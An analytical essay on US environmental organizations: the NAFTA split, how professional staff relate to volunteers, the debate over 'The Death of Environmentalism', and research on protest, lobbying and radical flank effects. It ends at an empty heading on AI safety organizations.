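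On September 15 the heads of six groups appeared with Vice President Al Gore to endorse the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Animal People's *Animal and habitat protection groups split on North American Free Trade Agreement* lists the six as the World Wildlife Fund, Conservation International, Audubon, the National Wildlife Federation, NRDC and EDF. The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace opposed the agreement.

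Supporters of NAFTA argued that rejecting it would leave the border as it was, already badly polluted. The side agreement at least allowed fines and trade sanctions when a government failed to enforce its environmental laws. In the Clinton White House's *NAFTA Notes* (1993), Representative Ron Wyden asked whether that wasn't better than choosing to "sit by while pollution increases under the status quo".

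Opponents doubted that the sanctions would work and worried about the treaty's effect on US pollution laws. Friends of the Earth predicted a polluters' paradise in Mexico, according to India Environment Portal's *Clinton scores over critics*. Friends of the Earth, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen had sued to force the government to study the treaty's environmental effects. A judge ruled for them in 1993, but an appeals court reversed the decision that September. The House approved NAFTA in November by 234 votes to 200.

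Both sides claimed to speak for large memberships. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the six supporters had 7.5 million members, while the Sierra Club and Greenpeace had 2.3 million. Most of the 7.5 million probably came from the National Wildlife Federation's very broad count of its members.

How professional a group was does not explain which side it took, since the opponents also had Washington offices and used lawyers to fight the deal. Whether a group had elections and chapters explains only a little more. The Sierra Club and EDF took the sides one would expect, but Audubon and the National Wildlife Federation supported the deal despite their chapters and affiliates.

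Mary Kelly, reviewing the side agreement, noted that five of the groups that endorsed the deal had relied partly on verbal promises the administration had reportedly made. Once they had endorsed it, they had little left to bargain with, a weakness that critics of access would expect. The three governments never used the sanctions before a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020. Michael McCloskey of the Sierra Club later told High Country News that the national groups were split between "the accommodators and those who are standing fast".

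### When volunteers hire staff

The journalist Mark Dowie concluded in *Losing Ground* (1995) that the movement's future lay with local groups, particularly those run by people of color, rather than with the national organizations. Relying on local groups would solve the problem only if they could grow without becoming like the national ones.

Pat Munday, a Montana environmentalist who has belonged to at least a dozen groups, wrote in High Country News that volunteers hire staff because they are overwhelmed by data, long meetings and technical questions. He described a small foundation devoted to one river, which began with a part-time director who worked about 20 hours a month and insisted that board members stay involved. The director raised money, became full-time, and needed a treasurer, a newsletter editor and other help. Eventually the members felt that they worked for the staff, and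 paying salaries seemed to come before protecting the river.

Another group wanted to keep more water in a river for an endangered fish. Ranchers in the group were worried about weeds, so it hired a weed coordinator and then held a large fundraiser each year to pay for herbicide and the coordinator's salary. A third group, formed around a polluted site, used a federal grant to hire a technical expert, who ended up running the group from an office 80 miles away. Members who disagreed were told, in effect, to keep up good relations with the agencies.

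Munday is a disappointed former member, and he has no count of groups where hiring went well. But none of these groups had a Washington office, so lobbying can't have caused the change. He also admits that board members may have become lazy once someone else was paid to stay informed, much as Michels expected of party members.

The Sierra Club had a similar problem on a larger scale, even though its members could vote on policy. In 1996 they voted for an end to logging in the national forests. High Country News reported that the staff supported the policy only in words.

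Some local groups got technical help without handing over control. Residents of Ponca City, Oklahoma, formed a group of about 150 members after oily sludge appeared in their basements. They camped outside the state capitol for three months and sued the refinery's owner, Conoco, which agreed in 1990 to a $23 million settlement. In 1984, groups like theirs had set up what became the National Toxics Campaign Fund. The fund ran a laboratory that tested soil and water for them, and it lent them organizers. By 1990 it was working with 1,200 local groups, so a few paid specialists could serve many groups that had no staff of their own.

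## Was "The Death of Environmentalism" right?

*The Death of Environmentalism*, an essay of about 12,000 words, is the best-known attack on the national groups. Michael Shellenberger, a publicist and political consultant, and Ted Nordhaus, a pollster, wrote it after working for many of those groups. According to Grist's *Don't Fear the Reapers*, they released it in October 2004 at a meeting of the Environmental Grantmakers Association, so their first readers were people who decide which groups get foundation money. A program director at the Nathan Cummings Foundation wrote the foreword.

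In "The Death of Environmentalism", Shellenberger and Nordhaus concluded that modern environmentalism "must die so that something new can live". Foundations and environmental groups had by then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on global warming over fifteen years, and the country still had no national law limiting it. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against the sort of treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol. In October 2003 it voted 55 to 43 against the McCain-Lieberman bill, which would have put a modest cap on carbon emissions.

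### The argument

Shellenberger and Nordhaus describe a routine that they say had not changed in forty years. A group defines a problem as environmental, works out a technical remedy, such as a cap-and-trade system or a mileage standard, and then sells it to legislators through lobbying, research reports, advertising and well-chosen allies. David Hawkins of NRDC, for example, told them that global warming was essentially a pollution problem like acid rain, so a cap with tradable permits should work again.

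"The Death of Environmentalism" argues that once a group labels a problem "environmental", it ignores obstacles that seem to belong to other issues, such as health insurance or trade. Shellenberger and Nordhaus call this "policy literalism". A group that wants lower emissions asks for lower emissions, and judges its proposal by how well it would work rather than by whom it would win over. It invites unions, churches and businesses to help with global warming but seldom asks what it could do for them. As a result, they argue, many people say they support action but few of them care much about it.

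The essay also explains why so many clever leaders did not notice that they were failing: their groups' membership and income had grown for thirty years, especially after George W. Bush's election in 2000. This is the essay's best point, and the history of direct mail strengthens it. Donors gave most under hostile administrations, so a group's income could rise because it was losing.

Shellenberger and Nordhaus wanted groups to choose their fights partly for what they would gain even if they lost. Opponents of abortion failed several times to ban one late-term procedure, but each attempt won them support, and eventually the ban passed. Environmentalists had lost repeatedly without getting any stronger. After the McCain-Lieberman bill got 43 votes in the Senate in 2003, Kevin Curtis of the National Environmental Trust said that a bill with at least 40 votes had a fair chance the next time.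 In June 2005 it got 38, partly because the sponsors had added subsidies for nuclear power that some Democrats disliked.

"The Death of Environmentalism" treats grassroots organizing as a mere tactic, although people sometimes cite the essay as a call to return to the grassroots. When asked how to speed up progress, most of the leaders interviewed for it suggested "more analysis, more grassroots organizing, more PR", and the essay treats all of these the same way. Adam Werbach, a former Sierra Club president interviewed for the essay, was blunter. In a December 2004 speech to the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco, he said that no amount of publicity or grassroots organizing would move global warming up the list of things Americans worry about (Werbach 2004). On this view, a group that kept its old message would still lose even if it rebuilt all its chapters.

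"The Death of Environmentalism" is therefore hard to cite as evidence that professional staff weakened the movement's ability to mobilize people. It argues that the groups had nothing to offer that would excite a majority. Werbach came closer to blaming professionalization. He pointed out that 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and that Congress passed the major environmental laws before the groups had hundreds of lobbyists or millions of paying members. In his account, the organizers felt they didn't know enough science, and the technicians took over.

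"The Death of Environmentalism" called for a broader vision and for alliances with unions, civil rights groups and businesses. Its example was the New Apollo Project, which Shellenberger and Nordhaus had both helped to start. The project proposed ten years of heavy public and private investment in clean energy to create three million jobs and free the country from foreign oil. They declined to say much more, arguing that the next steps should come from teams.

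### The fight over cars

The essay's longest example is the federal fuel-economy standard. Congress created it in 1975 with the support of the automakers and their union, the United Auto Workers, who hoped it would slow imports from Japan. Progress stopped in the mid-1980s. In 1990 a bill by Senator Richard Bryan to raise the standard fell just short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and in 2002 another attempt lost 62 to 38.

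Shellenberger and Nordhaus argue that environmentalists kept losing because they never offered the auto industry or its workers anything they needed. General Motors was spending $4.8 billion a year on health care, four times its profit, while its Japanese competitors could rely on a national health system. Environmentalists could have proposed help with those costs in return for better mileage. They say that anyone who suggested this would have been told that health care is not an environmental issue.

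They also accuse the groups of sinking Bryan's bill in 1991 by dropping it in exchange for the automakers' help in keeping oil drilling out of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Carl Pope of the Sierra Club called this "rubbish". His letter to grant-makers, *There Is Something Different About Global Warming* (Pope 2004), says that another senator's bill had combined a 37-mile-per-gallon standard with drilling in the refuge. The groups fought that bill because they expected negotiators with the House to keep the drilling and drop the standard. Bryan was among the first to join the filibuster against it, which he would hardly have done if environmentalists had just betrayed him. Pope was defending his own record, but his version is more specific. The essay takes its story from a journalist's book, and Pope complains that the authors interviewed him without asking about it.

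Pope also had an answer on workers. The Sierra Club had sought an alliance with the auto union as early as the Carter administration, and in 2002 it joined the steelworkers' union in asking the government to relieve steel companies of old pension and health costs. This was close to something the authors thought no environmental group would do. But Jason Mark of the Union of Concerned Scientists told them that nobody had yet put a big pension deal in front of the car companies. The groups had evidently thought about workers' interests but had not produced a bargain the auto union would accept.

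The old approach later did better than "The Death of Environmentalism" expected. The essay reported that almost every leader had said in private that the fuel-economy campaign, at least in its 2002 form, was dead. It also held that automakers were right to be confident of defeating California's new limits on greenhouse gases from cars in court. But in 2007 Congress required new vehicles to average at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020, and federal judges ruled against the automakers. Two years later the companies accepted national standards modeled on California's, the sort of technical rules that the essay had called political losers. However, General Motors and Chrysler were relying on federal bailout money in 2009, so the government was finally offering the industry something it needed, much as the essay had recommended.

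### The opinion polls

The essay's main statistics come from Environics, a market research firm. Werbach gave later figures in his speech.

| Percentage of Americans who agreed | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To preserve people's jobs in this country, we must accept higher levels of pollution" | 17 | 26 | 27 |
| Most people active in environmental groups are extremists | 32 | 41 | 43 |

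Both numbers rose sharply in the late 1990s, under a Democratic president, and then barely moved. With samples of 1,500 to 2,500 people, the changes after 2000 could be chance. The figures show that environmentalists' reputation had worsened, but they don't show a steady decline, and they can't show that the way the groups defined problems caused it. Even in 2004, nearly three-quarters of Americans did not agree that saving jobs required more pollution.

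The source of the 41 percent figure is somewhat unclear, since The New York Review of Books credited it to a Pew poll in 2005. Nordhaus also had a business interest in this kind of research, though neither this nor the unclear source makes the figures wrong. He directed a joint venture with Environics that adapted corporate marketing surveys for progressive groups, and the essay invites interested readers to get in touch.

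The claim that support was wide but shallow holds up better. Werbach said that only 3 to 5 percent of people would name an environmental issue as their community's most important problem, and other surveys found similar results. Shallow support made it harder to pass a climate law. But Bosso and Guber noted that concern had been about that low for decades. Congress had still passed laws in that time, such as the one on acid rain.

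### Was the definition to blame?

Pope agreed that progress on global warming was inadequate, that the groups had not mobilized the public enough to force politicians to act, and that the right had a better long-term strategy than the left. He thought hardly anyone disputed these points. But he rejected the claim that the groups had failed because of how they defined an environmental problem. They had used the same definition for wilderness, mercury in rivers and sewage in basements, and on those issues they had roused people and won. He concluded that something about global warming itself must explain the failure. People in Cleveland could see their river burn, and children in Los Angeles had to stay indoors on smoggy days, whereas global warming was distant and hard to picture.

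Pope made two other comparisons. Unions and health care campaigners had done at least as badly as environmentalists since 1980, though they didn't define their problems the way environmentalists did. And European countries, which the essay praises for their deep emissions targets, had also treated global warming as an environmental problem and chosen technical policies. He thought the difference was that Europe's coal and oil companies had less political power. These comparisons seriously weaken the central claim, because the essay never examines a case where environmentalists followed the same routine and succeeded.

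Even so, Pope and his critics agreed more than their tone suggests. He too thought that lobbying by interest groups would not solve global warming, and that "there is no elite solution" to it. He co-chaired the Apollo Alliance, the coalition behind the New Apollo Project, although he reported that its other leaders disliked the essay and had not seen it before its release.

Grist, an online environmental magazine, published replies from Pope and three other leaders. Phil Clapp of the National Environmental Trust wrote that climate legislation was following the same path as the acid rain law and predicted that McCain-Lieberman would pass in under five years, but it never passed. Clapp had been more accurate in his earlier interview with Shellenberger and Nordhaus, when he said that acid rain had involved a limited number of plants in one already regulated industry, while cutting carbon emissions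 would take a fifty-year campaign.

Frances Beinecke of NRDC answered that her group had built up a million members and activists, and that thousands had responded to an email sent to nearly half a million people after the 2004 election. But thousands out of half a million is a small share, and "The Death of Environmentalism" had argued that growing lists hid the movement's failure. Dan Carol of the Apollo Alliance made a better point, that campaigns were succeeding in the states while Washington was stuck. Technical remedies could pass where the politics were friendlier. In 2006 California passed a law to cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2009 a group of northeastern states began a cap-and-trade program for power plants.

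Pope's own suggestion did fairly well. Companies were planning about 112 gigawatts of new coal-fired power plants, and he proposed to fight each one locally, with methods the movement already knew. Developers later abandoned most of the plants. Cheap natural gas and the 2008 recession explain much of this, and the Sierra Club's campaign against coal drew on gas industry money that it later regretted taking. Still, local opponents and lawyers could delay a plant until it no longer made financial sense, which is good evidence against treating grassroots organizing as a mere tactic.

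By 2011, after the 2009–10 bill for a national cap-and-trade system for carbon had failed in Congress, at least one national leader sounded closer to the essay's view than to its critics'. Erich Pica, head of Friends of the Earth, told Common Dreams (2011) that the groups had lost "the big enchilada" and questioned whether there was a green movement at all.

"The Death of Environmentalism" advised environmentalists to stop worrying about what counts as environmental, and that advice has had a mixed history. Dan Becker, the Sierra Club's global warming director, warned that straying from the environment could make the movement lose its focus. The Club's troubles after it took up other causes may support his warning, though the paper had called for alliances over jobs and investment. Resources for the Future's *How the Environmental Movement Lost Its Soul* (2026) excerpts an *Atlantic* essay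 by the founder of the Conservation Strategy Fund, who argues that environmentalists made the opposite mistake by pursuing climate change as if it had nothing to do with wild places, and so lost touch with nature.

### Whom the authors asked

The essay thanks 27 people for sharing their thinking. Most worked for national or state groups, foundations or the government, and one was Nordhaus's father, an energy lawyer who had helped draft the 1975 fuel-economy law. Pope wrote that the authors had interviewed policy people and then complained of hearing only about policy. The criticism is fair, because the essay pronounces a whole movement dead. Two dozen interviews can show that the leaders of the national groups thought alike, but they provide no evidence about the thousands of local groups that had been fighting incinerators and waste dumps since the 1980s.

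Ludovic Blain, an environmental justice advocate, wrote in Grist that the essay should have been called "The Death of Elite, White, American Environmentalism". He exaggerated slightly when he said the essay considered only environmentalism led by white men, because it quotes Van Jones, a Black civil rights leader, at some length. But Jones appears as a supporter of the Apollo project, and the essay does not discuss the environmental justice movement.

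Nine environmentalists, most of them people of color, replied at greater length in *The Soul of Environmentalism*, which Salon's *Enviros catch the soul train* (2005) calls a "spirited response". The lead author was Michel Gelobter, who ran the policy group Redefining Progress. Another author, Richard Moore, was a founder of the organization behind the March 1990 letter to the national groups.

Shellenberger and Nordhaus opened their essay by honoring the environmental movement's elders. Gelobter and his coauthors replied, in an excerpt published by Grist, that the essay had left out the civil rights movement. Early environmental groups had borrowed from that movement, including the strategy of using federal law to override the states, and the Ford Foundation officer who first funded NRDC and EDF had written that the country needed "an NAACP for the environment". Gelobter and his coauthors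 also distrusted the essay's appeal to America's "core values", because "freedom" and "progress" had often served as cover for a system that exploited people of color.

They shared some of the essay's complaints about the national groups. According to a summary on the blog sustainablog, they objected mainly to dissolving environmentalism into a vague progressive movement, and wanted environmentalism to recover its radical roots. Rose (2005) reports in *Soul Searching* that Gelobter told the Ecology Center that Shellenberger and Nordhaus had pitched the essay to the people they thought had power, and so ignored those who had the answers. He had a point, since tenants' groups in Louisiana had been connecting housing, health and pollution for fifteen years, which is the sort of alliance the essay recommends.

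The choice of audience also made Pope suspect that the hidden message to foundations was "fund us instead", and The Wilson Quarterly's *Environmentalism's EKG* notes that other readers had similar suspicions. Shellenberger already ran the Breakthrough Institute, then a small organization and later a well-known think tank. Pope had an interest too, since he was writing to the same foundations on behalf of a group they funded.

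### The remedy after 2004

The case for the New Apollo Project rested largely on focus groups and polls. In 2003 its organizers held focus groups with undecided working-class voters in Erie, Pennsylvania, and Akron, Ohio. When Nordhaus asked how things were going, people talked about factories that had closed. When he described a big federal investment in clean energy, Werbach recalled, tired people became excited and started to sound like Sierra Club members. A poll then found that more than 70 percent of voters in the two states supported spending $30 billion a year on it. These results are encouraging, but the focus groups heard about the proposal from a friendly moderator, without the opposing arguments voters hear in a real campaign.

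The 2008 election tested the idea, as Democrats campaigned on clean energy and jobs and hardly mentioned global warming. *The Long Death of Environmentalism*, a speech Shellenberger and Nordhaus gave at Yale in 2011, called that election a proof of concept for their idea but called what followed a disaster. The stimulus spending on clean energy had created few jobs, mostly temporary and badly paid. Environmental groups had repackaged carbon caps as a jobs policy, although most credible economic models predicted that caps would reduce employment. The two men argued that this made a popular investment program look the same as an unpopular plan to limit carbon.

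Shellenberger and Nordhaus had a reasonable complaint, because Apollo had never included binding limits on carbon. Hawkins had objected to it for that reason in 2004. But "The Death of Environmentalism" had urged environmentalists to attack industry for blocking "millions of good new jobs", so Shellenberger and Nordhaus bear some responsibility for the promise.

In the 2011 speech, Shellenberger and Nordhaus credit Al Gore's 2006 film, *An Inconvenient Truth*, with reviving the climate movement almost on its own, and mention 12,000 young activists who met in Washington the next year. They also blame the film for a backlash. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who believed the world was warming fell from 79 percent in July 2006 to 71 percent in April 2008. The timing alone doesn't prove that the film caused the drop. But if they are right about the backlash, a message that mobilizes committed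 people may put off others whose support is needed to pass a law, and hiring more organizers would not solve that problem.

By then they had changed their remedy and wanted governments to invest in new technology, above all nuclear power. They called the combination of renewable energy and efficiency a dead end, and pointed out that solar power cost three to five times as much as fossil fuels. Its cost fell by roughly 90 percent over the following decade or so. They also cited Germany as a country warming to nuclear power, but within months it decided to close its reactors. They were right that clean energy had to become cheap before the world would adopt it quickly, but they had dismissed solar, which did become cheap.

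Pielke (2024) reports in *The Death of Environmentalism at 20* that when the Breakthrough Institute looked back on the essay again in 2024, Nordhaus said over dinner that it had got many of the little things wrong and many of the big things right. Some guests saw the essay's spirit in the 2022 climate law, which relied on subsidies and set no price on carbon. Pielke, who had been a senior fellow at the institute for ten years, agreed with Nordhaus about the essay but doubted that the law would noticeably speed up the decline of fossil fuels. The essay had proposed a harder test for a policy, that it divide its opponents and build its supporters' power over time. The 2022 law passed without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its subsidies early.

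## Which kinds of organization have influence?

Shellenberger, Nordhaus and Pope based their arguments mostly on campaigns they had worked on or watched. Sociologists and political scientists have tried to answer the question by comparing hundreds of groups and decades of lawmaking.

### What makes a local group effective

In 2003 the Sierra Club's leaders, who thought its local units were falling short of their potential, let a team of researchers study the units. Andrews, Ganz and colleagues (2010, *Leadership, Membership, and Voice*) interviewed the chairs of about 90 percent of the Club's local groups and state chapters, and collected questionnaires from 1,624 committee members. Their analysis covers only the local groups, which were run mostly by volunteers. The typical group had 1,091 listed members, but about 27 people took part at least occasionally, and four gave it five hours a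 week or more.

The researchers measured how often officials, reporters and candidates sought a group out, which is close to what critics of Big Green mean by access. A friendly local government and strong allies helped a group get this recognition. These two factors, the group's size and the money it received from the wider Club together explained 13 percent of the variation between groups. Adding what the groups did and how their leaders worked raised the figure to 48 percent. Officials and reporters paid more attention to groups that often lobbied, held public events and campaigned in elections. The number of members on paper made no clear difference.

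Participation depended on other things. Groups drew more people if they had more highly committed volunteers, a committee that worked as a team, and more frequent outings. Other things being equal, a group one point higher on a four-point scale of how often it ran outings had about a third more participants, so the old club's hikes apparently still attract people. A friendly local government made no difference to participation, which is encouraging for groups in hostile places.

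The study's main weakness is that the chairs supplied most of the answers, including how friendly the area was, how active the group was and how much attention it got, so an optimistic chair could score high on everything. Andrews and colleagues also observed each group only once, so they cannot rule out that groups become active because people already listen to them. The Sierra Club Foundation paid for part of the work. The researchers acknowledge that officials can consult a group without doing what it wants.

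Han, Andrews and colleagues found in *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations* that local units with more skilled and committed leaders had more political presence. But they used data from the same 2003 study, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

### Do paid staff help?

Andrews and Edwards could compare groups with and without paid staff. They identified 738 environmental organizations in North Carolina in 2002 and surveyed a random sample, 59 percent of which responded. About 42 percent of the groups had no paid staff, 31 percent had both staff and volunteers, and 28 percent had only staff. A representative of each group rated its impact from 1 to 5.

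| Average self-rated impact | Volunteers only | Staff and volunteers | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing members | 3.65 | 3.80 | 3.52 |
| Recognition in the community | 3.34 | 3.40 | 3.49 |
| Recognition by government | 2.70 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Effect on regulation | 2.36 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

Andrews and Edwards conclude that groups with both staff and volunteers are the most successful at mobilizing people, but their figures support this only weakly. The mixed groups' lead over volunteer groups could easily be chance. Their lead over staff-only groups passes only a loose statistical test, which chance alone would pass one time in ten. Andrews and Edwards made about a hundred such comparisons between the three kinds of group, so about ten would pass by luck. Staff-only groups also by definition use no volunteers, so it is not surprising that they reported less success at mobilizing people.

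Groups with paid staff lobbied the state government more and dealt more with state commissions, but they didn't feel better recognized by officials. Volunteer groups reported having more effect on regulation than mixed groups did.

The 15 groups that had used disruptive tactics, such as blocking roads or holding unauthorized sit-ins, rated themselves highest on all four kinds of impact. They also contacted environmental agencies and lobbied the state more than groups that never protested, which doesn't fit a neat division between insiders who negotiate and outsiders who disrupt. But there were only 15 of these groups and they rated their own impact, so the high ratings may mainly show that disruptive groups believe their tactics work.

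Survival is easier to check than success. In a master's thesis, *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, Kim (2012) followed 177 of the same groups to see which had become inactive by January 2010. Twenty-eight percent of the groups run entirely by volunteers had become inactive, compared with 14 percent of those with paid staff. The gap disappeared once Kim adjusted for differences such as membership, budget and the use of lawsuits, so Kim concluded that there was no evidence that groups with paid staff survive better.

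That conclusion is too strong. Paid staff may help a group survive by raising money and recruiting members, and adjusting for budget and membership removes that help from the comparison. The median budget was $260,000 for staffed groups and $5,000 for volunteer groups. Kim's sample also had only 35 inactive groups, too few to separate the effects of a dozen possible influences. Earlier studies don't settle the question either. Staggenborg found that professionals helped pro-choice groups last, but Kim cites research on small peace groups that found moderately professionalized groups less likely to survive than volunteer-run ones.

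Among the volunteer groups, those more involved in lawsuits were more likely to become inactive. Kim found no clear effect among staffed groups, which fits the idea that litigation favored organizations with specialists. But a group can also disband because it has won. Residents who stop an incinerator have little reason to keep meeting, and Kim would have counted their group as inactive, just like one that failed.

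### Protest, lobbying and new laws

Advocates of protest often cite a 2007 article by the sociologist Jon Agnone, *Amplifying Public Opinion*. He used data from the *New York Times* to compare how protest, public opinion, and conventional advocacy such as lobbying affected federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998. According to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, he found that each protest raised the likelihood of a pro-environmental law by 1.2 percent, while conventional advocacy had only a limited effect. Protest and public opinion also strengthened each other, because protest made legislators take more notice of what the public wanted.

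An increase of 1.2 percent is small. University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), which describes an earlier version of the research, counts 406 pro-environmental laws between 1960 and 1994, or nearly 12 a year. If the 1.2 percent applies to that rate, about seven protests would produce one more law. In the earlier version, Agnone reported that public opinion had little effect unless protests drew attention to it, but in the published article, by Grist's account, public opinion had some effect of its own. The estimates may therefore depend a good deal on the years and the model he used.

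The writer in Grist, who favored more protest, drew a much bolder conclusion. The writer claimed that Step It Up, a set of climate rallies that Bill McKibben and a few students organized in 2007 for $100,000, would improve the odds of federal action by between 1.2 and 10 percent, while conventional advocacy costing more than $150 million a year would have no measurable effect. This comparison is unfair to the lobbyists. Newspapers report protests but seldom a lobbyist's meeting with committee staff, so newspaper data probably miss most lobbying. A count of new laws also leaves out regulations, lawsuits and the bad bills that lobbyists stopped, which made up much of the staffed groups' work.

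Agnone later co-wrote a study more favorable to the large organizations. *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy 2010) examined what made Congress pay attention to environmental issues, and act on them, between 1961 and 1990. It found that every type of movement activity mattered, but especially the growth of national organizations. (McCarthy is the same author cited earlier for work from 1973.) An earlier version (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy 2006) criticized researchers for looking almost exclusively at the last stage of policymaking, the passage of laws. Its evidence strongly suggested that the movement also affected which issues Congress took up.

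These results are compatible with Agnone's, because national organizations may be good at getting an issue onto the agenda while protest persuades reluctant legislators to vote. But the number of national environmental organizations and the attention Congress gave to the environment both rose over those thirty years. Any two things that grow over the same period tend to look related, and with only thirty years of data it is hard to separate a real effect from a shared trend.

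Olzak and Soule (2009), in *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, studied laws from the same three decades and found that protest became more frequent after increases in institutional activity, meaning work through conventional channels. Protest would probably have fallen if lobbying and litigation had drained the movement's energy. But the finding covers the whole movement, so it could be true even if the groups that lobbied stopped protesting and others took over.

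Studies of one movement's effect on one kind of law may be too narrow. Petrow, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, notes that they usually find little. When he treated liberal movements as a group, he found that they influenced national opinion and how Congress voted, and that the effect was stronger when there were more Democrats. If he is right, some of what environmental groups achieved was due to other liberal movements that grew at the same time, and electing sympathetic legislators helped make protest work.

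### Does money win?

Environmentalists often blame their defeats on their opponents' money. The best test of this explanation is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They chose Washington lobbyists at random, weighted toward the more active ones, and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, many of which had never been in the news. They then interviewed more than 300 people involved and followed each issue for up to four years, starting in 1999.

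On most of the issues, policy did not change. The side that spent more on lobbying or gave more to campaigns won only about half the time, and the side with more members did no better. But the side with more high-level government officials working on its behalf won more than three-quarters of the time.

Money may still matter. On most of the issues, both sides were mixed coalitions, so a rich company might be on the same side as a poor charity and opposed by other rich companies. Baumgartner and his colleagues also argue that existing policy reflects the power of those who won earlier fights. An oil company that got its tax break decades ago only has to prevent change, and may not need to spend much. Money may also keep some issues from coming up at all, which a study of issues that lobbyists are working on can't detect.

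Still, the results suggest that a large budget or membership does not guarantee that a group will win a particular fight. Access also appears valuable, though officials may prefer to join a side that is already likely to win.

### Groups grow when an issue is already rising

Nearly all of this research has trouble separating cause from effect. Suppose a river catches fire, and alarmed people join environmental groups or protest, and Congress passes a law. Memberships, protests and laws will rise together, even if Congress was responding only to the fire. Something like this happened around 1970, when public alarm, the first Earth Day and the Clean Air Act amendments came within a few months of each other.

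The error can also go in the other direction. In the early 1980s, people joined the national groups because James Watt was threatening the laws they cared about. A researcher who looked only at those years would see membership rise sharply while environmental policy got worse, and might conclude that the growth in membership made policy worse.

A British study, *Modelling the fall and rise in the importance of the environment*, tried to separate these effects with monthly data from 2006 to 2019. It estimated several relationships at once, allowing influence to run in more than one direction. Protest tended to follow public attention to the environment, and could then increase that attention. A simple correlation between protest and public concern would therefore exaggerate what the protesters achieved.

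Another solution is to find something that affects turnout but is unrelated to how much people already care. The economists Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy used the weather on the first Earth Day, April 22, 1970. Unusually bad weather presumably kept people away from events in some places. Ten to twenty years later, support for the environment was weaker in those places, especially among people who had been of school age in 1970. The air there also had more carbon monoxide. This is some of the best evidence that turning people out has lasting effects. However, weather covers whole regions, which also differ in other ways, so one day's weather gives fewer independent comparisons than the number of towns suggests.

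### Radical flanks

Moderate groups may not need to mobilize people themselves if radicals do it for them. A radical group can increase or reduce the support or influence of moderate groups in the same cause. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect in the 1980s. He found that moderate civil rights organizations received more outside money as Black militancy grew in the 1960s, apparently because the militancy frightened donors.

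In two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. Participants read the same description of a moderate group working for animal rights or against climate change, along with a description of a second group that was either moderate or radical. People supported the first group more when the second used radical tactics, because the first then seemed more reasonable. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so they can be confident that the tactics caused the difference. But they measured opinions just after people read about the groups, so the experiments don't show whether radical tactics affect votes in Congress.

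Willer and Feinberg's 2020 experiments with Chloe Kovacheff had less encouraging results. In all six, people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property, supported the movement behind them less. In five, they also became less supportive of its cause. Both results can be true, because radicals may make a moderate group look better while reducing support for the cause. The moderate group would then have a larger share of a smaller pool of supporters.

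Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues looked for the effect in a real campaign rather than an online experiment. In November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests, and published the results in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, which was not involved in the protests, rose from about 50 to 53 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not rise comparably.

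The study had no control group, because practically everyone in Britain heard about the protests. The United Nations climate conference in Egypt was also under way that week, and news about it may have helped Friends of the Earth. Most of the authors worked for Social Change Lab, a research group founded by a former Extinction Rebellion organizer. A gain of three points is plausible but modest, and in 2024 a court sentenced five people who had planned the disruption to four or five years in prison.

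Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its street protests because the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licenses. But the Labour Party had been moving toward that policy before it took office, and Friends of the Earth and many others had also pressed for it, so nobody can say how much the motorway protests contributed.

In 2025, Laura Thomas-Walters and three colleagues reviewed about 50 recent studies of climate activism. They found strong evidence that activism affects public opinion and news coverage, but much less evidence that it changes policy or reduces pollution. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* is more optimistic, as one might expect from an organization that funds disruptive protest. It repeats Agnone's 1.2 percent and describes Schürmann's 2023 study of the school strike movement Fridays for Future in Germany.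 Legislators whose districts had more of these protests posted more about climate on Facebook and engaged more with climate policy in parliamentary debates. Such attention matters, but it is much less politically risky for a legislator than voting for an unpopular law.

### The three claims about the trade

This research gives little support to the claim that access necessarily crowds out organizing. During the 1970s, when the Sierra Club was hiring lobbyists and going to court, it grew from 3 local groups to 174, and by 2003 it had 343. Olzak and Soule's finding on protest and the North Carolina groups' habit of combining disruption with lobbying support the same conclusion. But 27 participants in a group of more than a thousand members is not many, and a club can add local groups without doing much to get people to take part in them. None of these studies shows whether the Sierra Club would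 have had more active members if it had spent its Washington budget on organizers.

None of these studies tests whether access makes a group dependent on those who grant it. Baumgartner and his colleagues help explain why a group might be tempted to keep quiet, since losing a powerful ally could hurt it more than losing a thousand members. A proper test would track a group's public positions as its allies gained and lost office, compare them with those of a similar group without such allies, and allow for honest changes of mind. According to radical flank research, a moderate group can benefit from protests it would never endorse, so its silence does not always weaken the movement and may even help the group look moderate.

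The claim that organizing is a skill has better support. In the Sierra Club study, committee members reported more improvement in skills such as delegating work and speaking in public if they had taken more training courses, had been active longer, or served on committees that worked as a team. But people who feel they are improving may also be more likely to stay and sign up for courses. Still, people probably learn to organize partly by doing it, and an organization that gives its members nothing to do offers them no practice. The surveys of Sierra Club and North Carolina groups can't show whether such an organization could recover the skill later, because each captured practices at only one point in time. That would take a study of groups that stopped organizing for years and then tried to start again.

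## How are AI safety organizations built and paid for?

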